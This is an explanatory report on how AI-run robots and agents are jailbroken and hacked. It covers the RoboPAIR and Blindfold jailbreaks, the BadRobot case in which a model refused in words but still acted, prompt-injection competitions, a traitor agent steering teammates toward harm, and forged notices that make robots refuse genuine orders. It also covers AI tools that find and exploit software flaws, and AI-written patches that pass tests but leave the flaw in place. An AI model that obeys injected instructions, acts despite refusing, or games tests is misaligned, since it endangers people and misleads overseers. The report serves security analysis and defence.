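| Nvidia Dolphins, a self-driving model | Its own | Everything | Seven short video clips, no vehicle |

The models refused direct requests for something harmful. With RoboPAIR, the researchers reached a 100% success rate on all three systems within days, according to GRASP Lab's *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots*. The goals of the attacks included delivering a bomb, spying on people and colliding with them, but no test involved a real bomb or any other weapon.

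Penn Engineering's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* recounts a case outside the study in which a YouTuber used a voice command to make a robot dog with a flamethrower shoot flames at him. The dog, Throwflame's Thermonator, is built on the Go2.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are now old models, so the 100% figure is not a current estimate. But the difficulty it exposed may be worse for armies. A household robot can have a flat rule against hurting people, whereas an armed robot needs rules about whom it may shoot and when, and an attacker can lie to it about both.

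### Blindfold, 2026

A model that recognises harmful requests may still accept a series of harmless ones, such as asking a household robot to pick up a phone and then walk to the oven. *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called Blindfold that exploits this. A language model on the attacker's own computer breaks a harmful goal into ordinary movements and surrounds the one that does the damage with harmless ones. Another program checks that the robot could perform the whole sequence.

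The researchers tested Blindfold on eight models in a household simulator, with 187 harmful instructions. Every model had an extra safeguard that checked both the request and the resulting plan. Blindfold still got past it in a single attempt more than 80% of the time on every model. With GPT-4o, it succeeded 93.2% of the time. The researchers then tried three other defences with GPT-4o. The best of them, which checks the model's output against formal safety rules, lowered the rate to 76.5%.

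An attack that gets past the safeguard can still fail if the robot doesn't complete the task. GPT-4o completed 77.6% of the attacks that got through, so about 72% of all attempts had the intended effect. The smaller Phi-4-14B let through more attacks, 98.1%, but completed only 46.9% of those, or about 46% of all attempts. GPT-4o, the more capable model, was slightly harder to fool but considerably better at carrying out the attacks that got through.

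Another test used a real robot arm run by GPT-4o. Of 20 harmful instructions, 18 got past the safeguards and the arm carried out 12. A toy stood in for the person and water for a toxic liquid, though the model's instructions described them as real. The arm had no weapon. Its built-in limits on speed, acceleration and joint angles were active, but they don't detect whether the gripper is closing on a person's hair or on something else. The researchers supplied the coordinates of objects, which made the attack easier than it would be in an unfamiliar place.

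All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would resist. An attacker using Blindfold must be able to give the robot orders and observe its surroundings beforehand. If an armed robot had proper authentication, Blindfold would be most useful to someone who already had a stolen tablet and wanted the robot to do something its AI would normally refuse.

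### Two competitions

In spring 2025, almost 2,000 people took part in a public competition to make software agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed in every job. Attacks that hid instructions in outside material worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. This is a concern for a robot that has to look at an enemy's surroundings, because the enemy could place instructions there.

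The organisers then replayed a selection of the successful attacks, and most models broke nearly all the rules within 10 to 100 tries. More capable models tended to resist attacks slightly better, but there were many exceptions. GPT-4.5, for example, was about ten times larger than GPT-4o and performed better on ordinary tests, but its robustness did not improve to match.

In the second competition, which used only hidden instructions, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer to the user showed no trace of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to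 aim for, so most real attackers would have a harder time.

The researchers compared these rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of *r* = −0.31 (*p* = 0.3).

### What a correlation of −0.31 means

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It runs from −1, where one falls steadily as the other rises, through 0, where there is no straight-line relationship, to 1, where both rise together steadily. The coefficient of −0.31 here means that attacks tended to succeed less often against models with higher science scores, but the relationship was weak. Squaring it shows that the science scores account for about 10% of the variation in attack success.

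The *p*-value of 0.3 means that if capability and robustness were unrelated, a sample of 13 models would still show a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 30% of the time. The result therefore doesn't rule out chance, but it isn't evidence that capability makes no difference. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are consistent with capability protecting quite strongly or doing slight harm. With 13 models, the correlation would have to reach about −0.55 to pass the conventional 5% threshold. A correlation of −0.31 would pass only with about 40 models.

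Even this overstates how much the sample can show, because the formula assumes 13 unrelated models. Three were Claude models and two were versions of GPT-5, and models from one company share training methods. Those methods seem to matter more than capability. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2, though both models scored around 85% on the science test. Within the Claude family, the rate fell steadily as capability rose, from 1.3% to 1.0% to 0.5%, but the effect of capability can't be separated from that of the company's safety training using only three models from one company.

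### Accidents, traitors and a newer model

Models can also get bad information when no one is attacking them. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on tasks in which something was missing, irrelevant or wrong, such as an incorrect description of a tool. On average, the models lost 21.8% of their normal score on one set of tasks and 26.4% on the other. More capable models tended to lose less, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant. The three most capable, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3, lost less than half as much on average as the rest. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were only one point apart on the capability index, and one lost 4.4% on the first set while the other lost 46.6%.

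These were disturbances rather than attacks, and a model that copes well with random errors can still fail when an attacker chooses the errors. But the researchers also examined 30 failures by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that it usually treated the altered information as correct, which an attacker could exploit.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, August 2025) reports the opposite trend in teams of software agents where one member secretly tried to get the others to do something harmful. That agent succeeded 67.6% of the time when the team ran on a small Llama model and 81.7% when it ran on a larger one. The rate was 62.4% with GPT-4o-mini and 75.5% with the more capable GPT-4.1.

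In these tests the traitor always ran on the same model as its victims, so a better model also made the traitor better at lying. That can't fully explain the results, because when the researchers replaced the traitor with a single fixed sentence, the larger Llama model still did more harm than the smaller one (64.1% against 52.0%). Perhaps the larger model was better at completing whatever it started, as GPT-4o was in the Blindfold tests. Qwen3 is an exception to the pattern, at 40.1% compared with 70.8% for the older Qwen2.5. Adding an agent that only watched for traitors cut the traitor's success rate by 27% to 63%, depending on the model.

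Newer versions aren't always more robust. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried to jailbreak three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. One kind of attack reworded each request persuasively and tried it once, while the other used the model's replies to search for a wording that worked.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 (newest) |
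|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Share of attempts that drew any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Search, counting only answered attempts | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, counting only answered attempts | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5 did well partly because it sometimes didn't answer. When it did, the search succeeded against it about as often as against Opus 4.8. In the persuasion row, by contrast, the attack succeeded far more often against Fable 5.1 than against its predecessor, even when both had answered.

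Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, which may have inflated Fable 5.1's rate. But a generally stronger attacker should have helped about equally with every kind of request, and Fable 5.1 resisted the search better than Fable 5 on child-safety requests. The test covered harmful text rather than hidden instructions or robots, and Franco did not measure capability. Still, an army that switched its robots to the latest version of the model, assuming it was safer, could have made them easier for an attacker to persuade.

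### A small chance, many tries

At a success rate of 1% per attempt, a determined attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, by the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table also applies the formula to the best and worst rates from the 2026 competition.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 300 tries | Tries for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
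| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 78% | 139 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | 69 |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 8 |

Attacks on language models are not independent like rolls of a die, because one failure is evidence about whether the next try will work. The competition gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario if spread evenly. At a 0.5% success rate per try, the formula predicts at least one success in about 80% of the scenarios, but participants succeeded in only 13 of the 37 (35%). Uneven effort may explain some of the gap. But probably some scenarios were much easier than average, and in others hundreds of attempts failed because the model had no weakness that these participants could find.

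Later attempts can also add little when they are too similar to earlier ones. In Franco's tests, more than half of the successful searches against the two Fable models succeeded at the first step, and later rewordings added less and less. But in the competition, attempts kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate over thousands of tries, perhaps because hundreds of people brought different ideas.

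If a hundred robots running the same model pass the same enemy sign, most likely nearly all of them will ignore it or nearly all will obey it. The enemy therefore has fewer independent chances to succeed than against robots running different models, but a success would affect nearly the whole fleet.

Detection changes the sum more than anything else. Suppose the defender notices each failed attempt with probability *d* and then shuts the attacker out for good. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding, with unlimited patience, is

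*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)·*d*)

If each attempt has a *p* = 1% chance of success and the defender detects none of the failures, the attacker will eventually succeed. If the defender catches one failure in ten, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding drops to about 9%, and if the defender catches half, it drops to 2%. Without detection, halving *p* only delays the attacker's success. An army with limited money might therefore do better to improve its alarms than to buy a slightly more robust model.

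A lockout after three failures is simpler still and limits the attacker's chance of success to about 3%. But if the lockout disables the robot instead of blocking the attacker, the attacker can disarm it by failing three times on purpose. Neither measure works against an attacker who practises elsewhere. Blindfold does its planning on the attacker's computer and needs only one attempt on the target, and anyone with a captured robot can practise on it in private as often as necessary.

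An attacker may not need to practise on the same model that the robot runs. Dziemian and colleagues replayed on other models the attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, and between 44% and 81% of them worked. None of the replayed attacks that had broken the weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. An enemy who doesn't know which model a robot runs could therefore prepare on the toughest public model and hope that the robot's is weaker.

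### The best case for capable models

The strongest models now resist far more attempts than the weakest. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs 8 for an even chance of success when each has an 8.5% chance of working, and 139 when each has a 0.5% chance. Making 139 attempts may take minutes on a computer, but in a field, where each might mean putting up another sign in front of an armed robot, it could take weeks and people could die.

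Newer models seem to resist attacks better. The replayed attacks from the 2026 competition succeeded 16% of the time against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Old tricks such as writing a request in code or splitting it into pieces have almost stopped working, with success rates of at most 0.2% in about 47,000 attempts each on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Every model in the 2025 competition failed in every job, while Claude Opus 4.5 resisted the attacks in nearly two thirds of its scenarios the following year. That last comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because participants in 2025 made around 1,900 attempts per model and job, about six times as many as in 2026.

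Training aimed at robustness probably explains much of why some models resist attacks better than others. Dziemian's team concluded that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability, and Fable 5.1's improvement on child-safety requests, where its predecessor had been weak, fits that view. Such training doesn't guarantee robustness, though. Meta's SecAlign-70B, trained specifically to resist prompt injection, was in a group of open models that were generally easier to break than Claude or GPT.

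Capability may still help indirectly. A model can reject a sign as out of place only if it can interpret the scene correctly, and robustness training can achieve more with a model that reasons well. This would explain why the most capable models often do well against attacks, even though capability alone isn't enough. A sensible buyer would attack the exact version that will run on the robot and repeat the test after every update.

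### When should a robot refuse an order?

A robot that refused suspicious orders would stop some attackers, but it would also sometimes refuse its rightful operator. The persistence formula applies to these mistakes too. If a robot wrongly refuses 1% of genuine orders and receives 200 of them on a mission, the chance that it refuses at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Most of these refusals would be a nuisance, but a few could come while soldiers were waiting for covering fire.

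How suspicious the robot should be depends on which mistake is worse. Let *q* be the probability that an order is false, *H* the harm from obeying a false order and *R* the harm from refusing a genuine one. Refusing does less expected harm when *q*·*H* is greater than (1 − *q*)·*R*, which means when

*q* > *R* / (*R* + *H*)

If firing on a false order would be 20 times as bad as delaying a genuine one, the robot should refuse once the chance of a false order exceeds about 5%. If both mistakes would lead to the same number of deaths, the threshold is 50%. The robot can therefore be right to refuse an order to fire on a quiet patrol but obey it during a retreat, even if the evidence about who sent it is the same. The AI would have to estimate *q*, *R* and *H* under fire, and an attacker can influence all three estimates by giving it false information about the battle.

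A model that answers less often doesn't necessarily judge better, as Fable 5 showed. An army could make its robots look very secure in a test by making them refuse many orders, so any test of resistance to false orders should also count the genuine orders the robots refuse.

A model's verbal refusal must also stop the robot from acting. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier attack, BadRobot, in which a model refused in words but still carried out the harmful action. A separate program between the model and the motors could block the movement whenever the model refuses, as long as an intruder with root access can't bypass both and send commands directly to the motors.

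An enemy can also exploit a robot's caution. In Samarakoon and colleagues' experiment, two of the notes were disguised as safety or calibration notices and told the robot not to use the blue basket, which its operator had asked for. Notes that claimed authority or forbade the right action were among those that worked on all three models. On a battlefield, a forged notice that the road ahead is closed for safety could keep a robot from delivering ammunition to soldiers, even if the enemy never took control of it. A more cautious robot might be easier to stop this way.

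Designers can reduce the harm from wrong refusals by limiting refusals to actions that can't be undone. A robot can drive to the wrong place and come back, so it could obey suspicious driving orders and flag them. It would refuse only to fire, and would immediately tell the operator what looked wrong. The operator could overrule the refusal with a second key that isn't stored on the tablet. This would stop a thief who has only the tablet, but a soldier under fire would need a few more seconds to get the robot to shoot.

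## AI that finds software flaws, for attackers and defenders

An attacker who finds a flaw in a robot's ordinary software doesn't have to get the robot's AI to accept an order. Finding such flaws used to take people who knew robots well, but AI models can now do much of the searching, both for attackers and for people who want to fix the flaws.

### Robot hacking before and after AI

Cerrudo and Apa (2017), of the security company IOActive, reported nearly 50 flaws in technology from six robot makers in *Hacking Robots Before Skynet*, and said a deep audit would have taken much more time and money. Most of the robots sent critical information without proper encryption, and important services accepted commands without a password. Lucas Apa recalls in IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) that most people in 2017 thought an attacker needed deep knowledge of robot software and hardware,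 a barrier Apa considered thin but real.

In September 2025 Alias Robotics, the company behind the Robot Immune System, ran an AI agent on a Unitree G1 humanoid to look for ways to attack Unitree's servers. The agent, called CAI, is a free program in which language models plan and run security tests. According to *Cybersecurity AI*, a brief by Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, CAI listed the robot's live connections, tried to log in to a server, which rejected it, and drew up a list of possible attacks. It also prepared logins with the robot's own certificates, but the researchers did not let it use those logins.

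The claim of "autonomous exploitation capability" is too strong for an agent that exploited nothing. People had also done the hardest work beforehand. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes taking the robot apart, copying its files and working out how its encryption worked, and Makris and Finisterre had already found the Bluetooth flaw that gives root access.

CAI did more of the work in a March 2026 study that Apa contributed to, which has the same main title, *Cybersecurity AI*. The researchers gave it only the product names of three consumer robots: a Hookii lawnmower, a Hypershell exoskeleton that helps people walk, and a HOBOT window cleaner. CAI looked for network and wireless connections, tested them for weaknesses and built working attacks where it could. Human operators guided it and intervened for safety when a test reached a maker's servers. Together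 they found 38 flaws, 30 of which they rated critical or high.

On the lawnmower, one flaw led to another. CAI found a debugging service that gave root access to anyone on the local network. It also found login details on the robot that were the same in every Hookii mower. These let it connect to Hookii's message server, which still had its default administrator password. From there, CAI could see 267 connected mowers and send commands to any of them.

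The three assessments took about seven hours in total, against an estimated 33 hours for human experts. The researchers warn that these times are approximate and not controlled measurements. They also write that the flaws would previously have taken "months" of specialised research, which doesn't fit their 33-hour estimate. An independent human team examined the exoskeleton in about five hours, with similar results.

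CAI therefore seems to have made expert work several times faster, without finding much that experts would have missed. It is less clear whether CAI can replace the experts. The researchers say anyone with such tools could now do this work, but the people guiding CAI worked in robot security. A test with beginners guiding it would be better evidence.

The flaws were also easy ones. All three robots left important connections without authentication, the same basic mistake that Cerrudo and Apa had found nine years earlier.

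### What the leading models can find

Programmers have long searched for flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes. But a robot dog's software doesn't crash when it obeys a forged command. It has a logic bug, which means it breaks a rule its designers intended it to follow, and an automatic tool can't detect the bug unless the tool checks for that rule.

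Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published on 2 December, reports tests of four ways of using AI to find logic bugs. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the method. The researchers chose 21 known bugs in four widely used programs, including the database SQLite, and gave the model the source code from before each bug was fixed. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs per bug. It succeeded if an input made the old and fixed versions behave differently. In half the trials, the researchers also told the model which rule the program was supposed to follow.

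The table gives the results for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had kept the first Mythos model from the public because it was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws, according to *Mythos and Cybersecurity* on Schneier on Security.

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The AI reads the code and tests its suspicions | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| The AI tries to argue, informally, that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
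| The AI helps a fuzzer | 0 | 1 |
| The AI works with a tool that calculates which inputs reach which code | 0 | 13, of which the tool confirmed 2 |

More capable models found many more bugs. With the first method and no hints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Knowing the rule also helped a great deal, which fits the experience with verified software, where deciding what to prove is now the hard part. Some rules, such as "obey only the operator", are obvious to both attackers and defenders. But a robot's maker can also give the AI rules that an outsider would have to guess, such as how long the weapon should stay armed after the link fails.

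Because these bugs were public, some might have appeared in a model's training data. New discoveries are better evidence, and Modern Robotics lists several from the same project. Claude found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source design for a security chip, and one in macOS that gave any local user root access. It also found more than a hundred errors in the part of Linux that checks small programs before they run inside the operating system's core, and holes in the compiler for Rust, a language many engineers choose because it prevents memory errors. A robot could depend on Linux and Rust even if its maker wrote none of their code.

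Models can also turn flaws into attacks. In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attacks developed by an unreleased model. One ran the attacker's code on a Linux computer without the user doing anything. Another got past the Android lock screen. The Vision 60's control app runs on Android, so an army may not be able to rely on the lock screen to protect a stolen tablet, although nobody has reported trying the attack on a robot's control station.

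*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) reports Google's six-month comparison of an AI system, BigSleep, with a specialised fuzzer. Both searched the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities that led to a repair, and the fuzzer found 37. The overlap was 25% by one method and about 60% by another. Even at the higher figure, each tool found many flaws that the other missed, so a maker who uses only one leaves flaws that an attacker could find with the other.

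OpenAI is doing similar work. Modern Robotics mentions that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model found flaws in the Firefox browser, and in June 2026 the company announced Project Daybreak, an effort with several partners to repair software at scale.

### The encryption warning

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but said these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

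The agencies did not say what the discoveries were. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which some of the newest encryption standards are based on. It isn't clear whether the agencies meant that work. The NSA still recommends the lattice-based standards. It told operators of the most sensitive military networks to switch faster to encryption that should withstand quantum computers and to remove several older methods, but it did not say that anyone had broken those methods.

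A datalink uses cryptography for secrecy and for authentication, and the warning matters less for authentication. The NSA said adversaries are already storing encrypted data to unlock later, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026). An enemy who records a robot's video today and decrypts it in five years may learn something about how the unit fights. But a forged command is useful only while the robot still accepts the key. If firing keys expire after four hours, an attacker who takes a month to recover one can't fire anything with it.

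Lattice cryptography is a public-key method, as is RSA, an older method that the NSA accepts in a larger version as a stopgap. Makers also use public-key methods to sign software updates. Anthropic's lattice result doesn't affect the 128-bit codes that can protect a robot's commands, because those codes come from a single secret that both ends share. But the two ends often use a public-key method to agree on that secret by radio, and an attacker who could break this step quickly enough would get the secret and could then forge commands. A unit can avoid this by loading the secret through a cable before the mission.

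Software updates are a harder case because the key that a robot uses to check them may be in a chip that nobody can alter. If somebody breaks the signature method, they can sign malicious updates, and the army may have to replace the chip in every robot. The NSA warned that buyers who don't ask for quantum-resistant protection up front could face "costly hardware replacement". A presidential order from June requires organisations to move the most important systems to new digital signatures by 2031, and a large drone bought now could easily still be flying then.

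For the Vision 60 in INCIBE's first advisory, none of this matters much, because it accepted commands with no cryptographic check at all.

### Finding, fixing and installing

A flaw in a fielded robot remains dangerous until somebody finds it, engineers repair it and the owner installs the repair. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build an attack. AI can therefore help the attacker even if it speeds up both sides' searches equally. Suppose the repair takes 30 days and installation another 60, with or without AI. Faster searches would not shorten those 90 days.

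| | Slow search | Both sides work ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Defender finds the flaw | Day 300 | Day 30 |
| Engineers finish the repair | Day 330 | Day 60 |
| The last robot receives it | Day 390 | Day 120 |
| Attacker has a working attack | Day 400 | Day 40 |
| Result | Safe, with 10 days to spare | Some robots exposed for 80 days |

The defender loses the lead because the last two steps are no faster than before. If the maker had searched for the flaw before selling the robots, it could have repaired it at the factory, and nobody would have had to install a fix.

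Repairs are already falling behind at large companies. At a Microsoft meeting in May 2026, a manager said that Mythos was finding flaws faster than engineers could fix them, according to a ProPublica story in Techdirt's *bug hunting* archive. In April alone, it had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the number of new flaws listed in the public catalogue each month has doubled in 2026, and that half of those found by AI let an attacker run code remotely. People also have to check the reports, and they have yet to check most of what Mythos found.

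AI can also write repairs, but less reliably than it finds flaws. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious flaws under varying conditions. The models seldom closed every route to the flaw without changing what the program did. Sometimes they added code that passed the tests but left the cause in place. The researchers deliberately gave incomplete or wrong information in some trials, which lowers the overall success rate, and stronger models have come out since. But even a small unintended change of timing in a robot dog's balance software could make the robot fall.

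Once the maker releases a repair, attackers can compare the old and new software to see what changed, and they may soon be able to turn that into an attack. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic took less than a day, and less than $2,000 of computing, to turn a known Linux flaw into an attack that gains root access. In another test, Mythos Preview turned known Firefox crashes into working attacks in 72.4% of trials, while the older Opus 4.6 managed less than 1%. That test removed some of the browser's protections, which made the task easier. Even so, a robot that receives its updates two months late is at much greater risk now than when a specialist needed several weeks to build an attack.

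### A database of robot flaws

The best figures on how often makers fix flaws in their robots come from a public database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they use. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched it on 2 December. VicOne, a Tokyo company that protects vehicles and robots from hacking, helped to build it, according to The Robot Report.

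Modern Robotics gives the group's first results. An attacker could exploit 897 of 1,134 assessed flaws (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, and only eight required touching the hardware. Only 255 of the records are specific to robots, so the 79.1% figure describes robots less well than it seems to. Of those 255, 167 (65.5%) let an attacker in over a network with no login and no action by the user. By the group's own judgement, 81 could seriously affect people's physical safety.

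It found confirmed evidence of a repair for 127 of the 255 robot flaws (49.8%), compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software. Some of the gap may exist because robot repairs are less public. Much AI software is open source, so anyone can see a repair, while a robot maker may send one to its customers without announcing it. The database also contains only published flaws. The *Cybersecurity AI* researchers chose not to request CVE numbers for the 38 flaws they found, because they think the CVE catalogue does little to get flaws repaired. An owner of one of those three robots who searches the catalogue by number will not find these flaws.

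But publicity does not easily explain a gap this wide, and other evidence suggests that robot makers are slow to fix flaws. Mayoral-Vilches cites an earlier review which found that makers left known robot flaws open for several years on average. When IOActive reported its findings in 2017, four of six makers replied. Two promised fixes but never delivered them, and one flaw was fixed more than a year later. In 2026 Hypershell told researchers that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports".

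A confirmed repair also only means that one exists. The database doesn't show how many owners have installed it.

### Who gains?

Mayoral-Vilches argues that only AI defenders can keep up with AI attackers, because people are too slow. The 2026 study proposes AI agents that learn a robot's normal behaviour, write and install software fixes while it runs, and warn the rest of the fleet. Alias Robotics sells such protection, but the argument has some merit. A robot that has lost its datalink can't get help from a person, and no army could employ enough people to watch thousands of robots for signs of intrusion.

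The company's own studies support it less than he suggests, though. CAI got into the lawnmower through a missing password and login details that every mower shared. Hookii could have prevented that without AI, by adding a login screen and giving each mower its own keys. An AI that repairs its own robot would also need permission to replace programs, and an attacker who took over the AI would gain that permission. The AI would have to either bypass signed updates or carry a signing key that the enemy could capture. Detecting intruders and locking the weapon seem safer jobs for it than rewriting the software.

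Others expect defenders to gain most, because they can search first. On this reasoning, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Google's BigSleep examines new Chrome code every day, often before the public receives it. Groß advises other makers to use both AI and fuzzers in the same way. The maker also has the source code and knows what rules the program is meant to follow, while an attacker may have only the finished program. Makers can also use AI-written proofs to rule out some kinds of flaw, as in Anthropic's work on open-source libraries.

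This is the stronger argument when a robot has not yet been sold. CAI found the flaws in the three consumer robots in an afternoon's work, and their makers could have run the same free program before the first sale. But one search isn't enough. Without hints, Mythos 5.2 found at least four of Anthropic's 21 test bugs that Mythos 5 had missed using the same method. A robot that passes a search by one year's best model may still have flaws that the next year's model can find, and by then the robot is in the field and its maker has lost its head start.

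A maker also has to be willing to learn about flaws in its products. Giving fifty organisations early access to Mythos did not help the customers of a company that refuses to read reports of such flaws.

Makers and owners may update fielded robots too slowly for AI to help much. The database fits this view, and so does the Vision 60, since INCIBE had reported no repair for it by early December. But some repairs are quick. A researcher found that an attacker who copied the certificate from one Shark robot vacuum could send commands to others. The maker, SharkNinja, corrected the permissions on its servers in July 2026, so owners didn't have to install anything.

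An army may not be able to use this method. It has good reasons to keep a weapon off its maker's servers, since an intruder there could reach the whole fleet, but then the maker can't use those servers to fix flaws. Soldiers have to update each robot by radio or cable. The enemy destroys many of the cheap ground robots at the front, and each replacement arrives with the latest fixes if the factory keeps its software current. Expensive machines that last for years don't get this benefit.

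The same AI can help defenders find flaws in robots still in development and help attackers find flaws in robots already in use. An army with both kinds would do well to use AI on the older robots first, starting with flaws an enemy could exploit by radio, because the enemy may already be looking for them.

When a flaw has no fix, an army can sometimes block access to it. If a robot uses Bluetooth only for its first set-up, soldiers could disable it afterwards, by removing the antenna if the software has no setting to turn Bluetooth off. The Vision 60's lack of authentication is harder to protect against. An army could send the commands through its own encrypted radio, with one unit on the tablet and one on the robot, and switch off the robot's Wi-Fi and mobile connection. It would also have to seal the robot's open network and USB ports.
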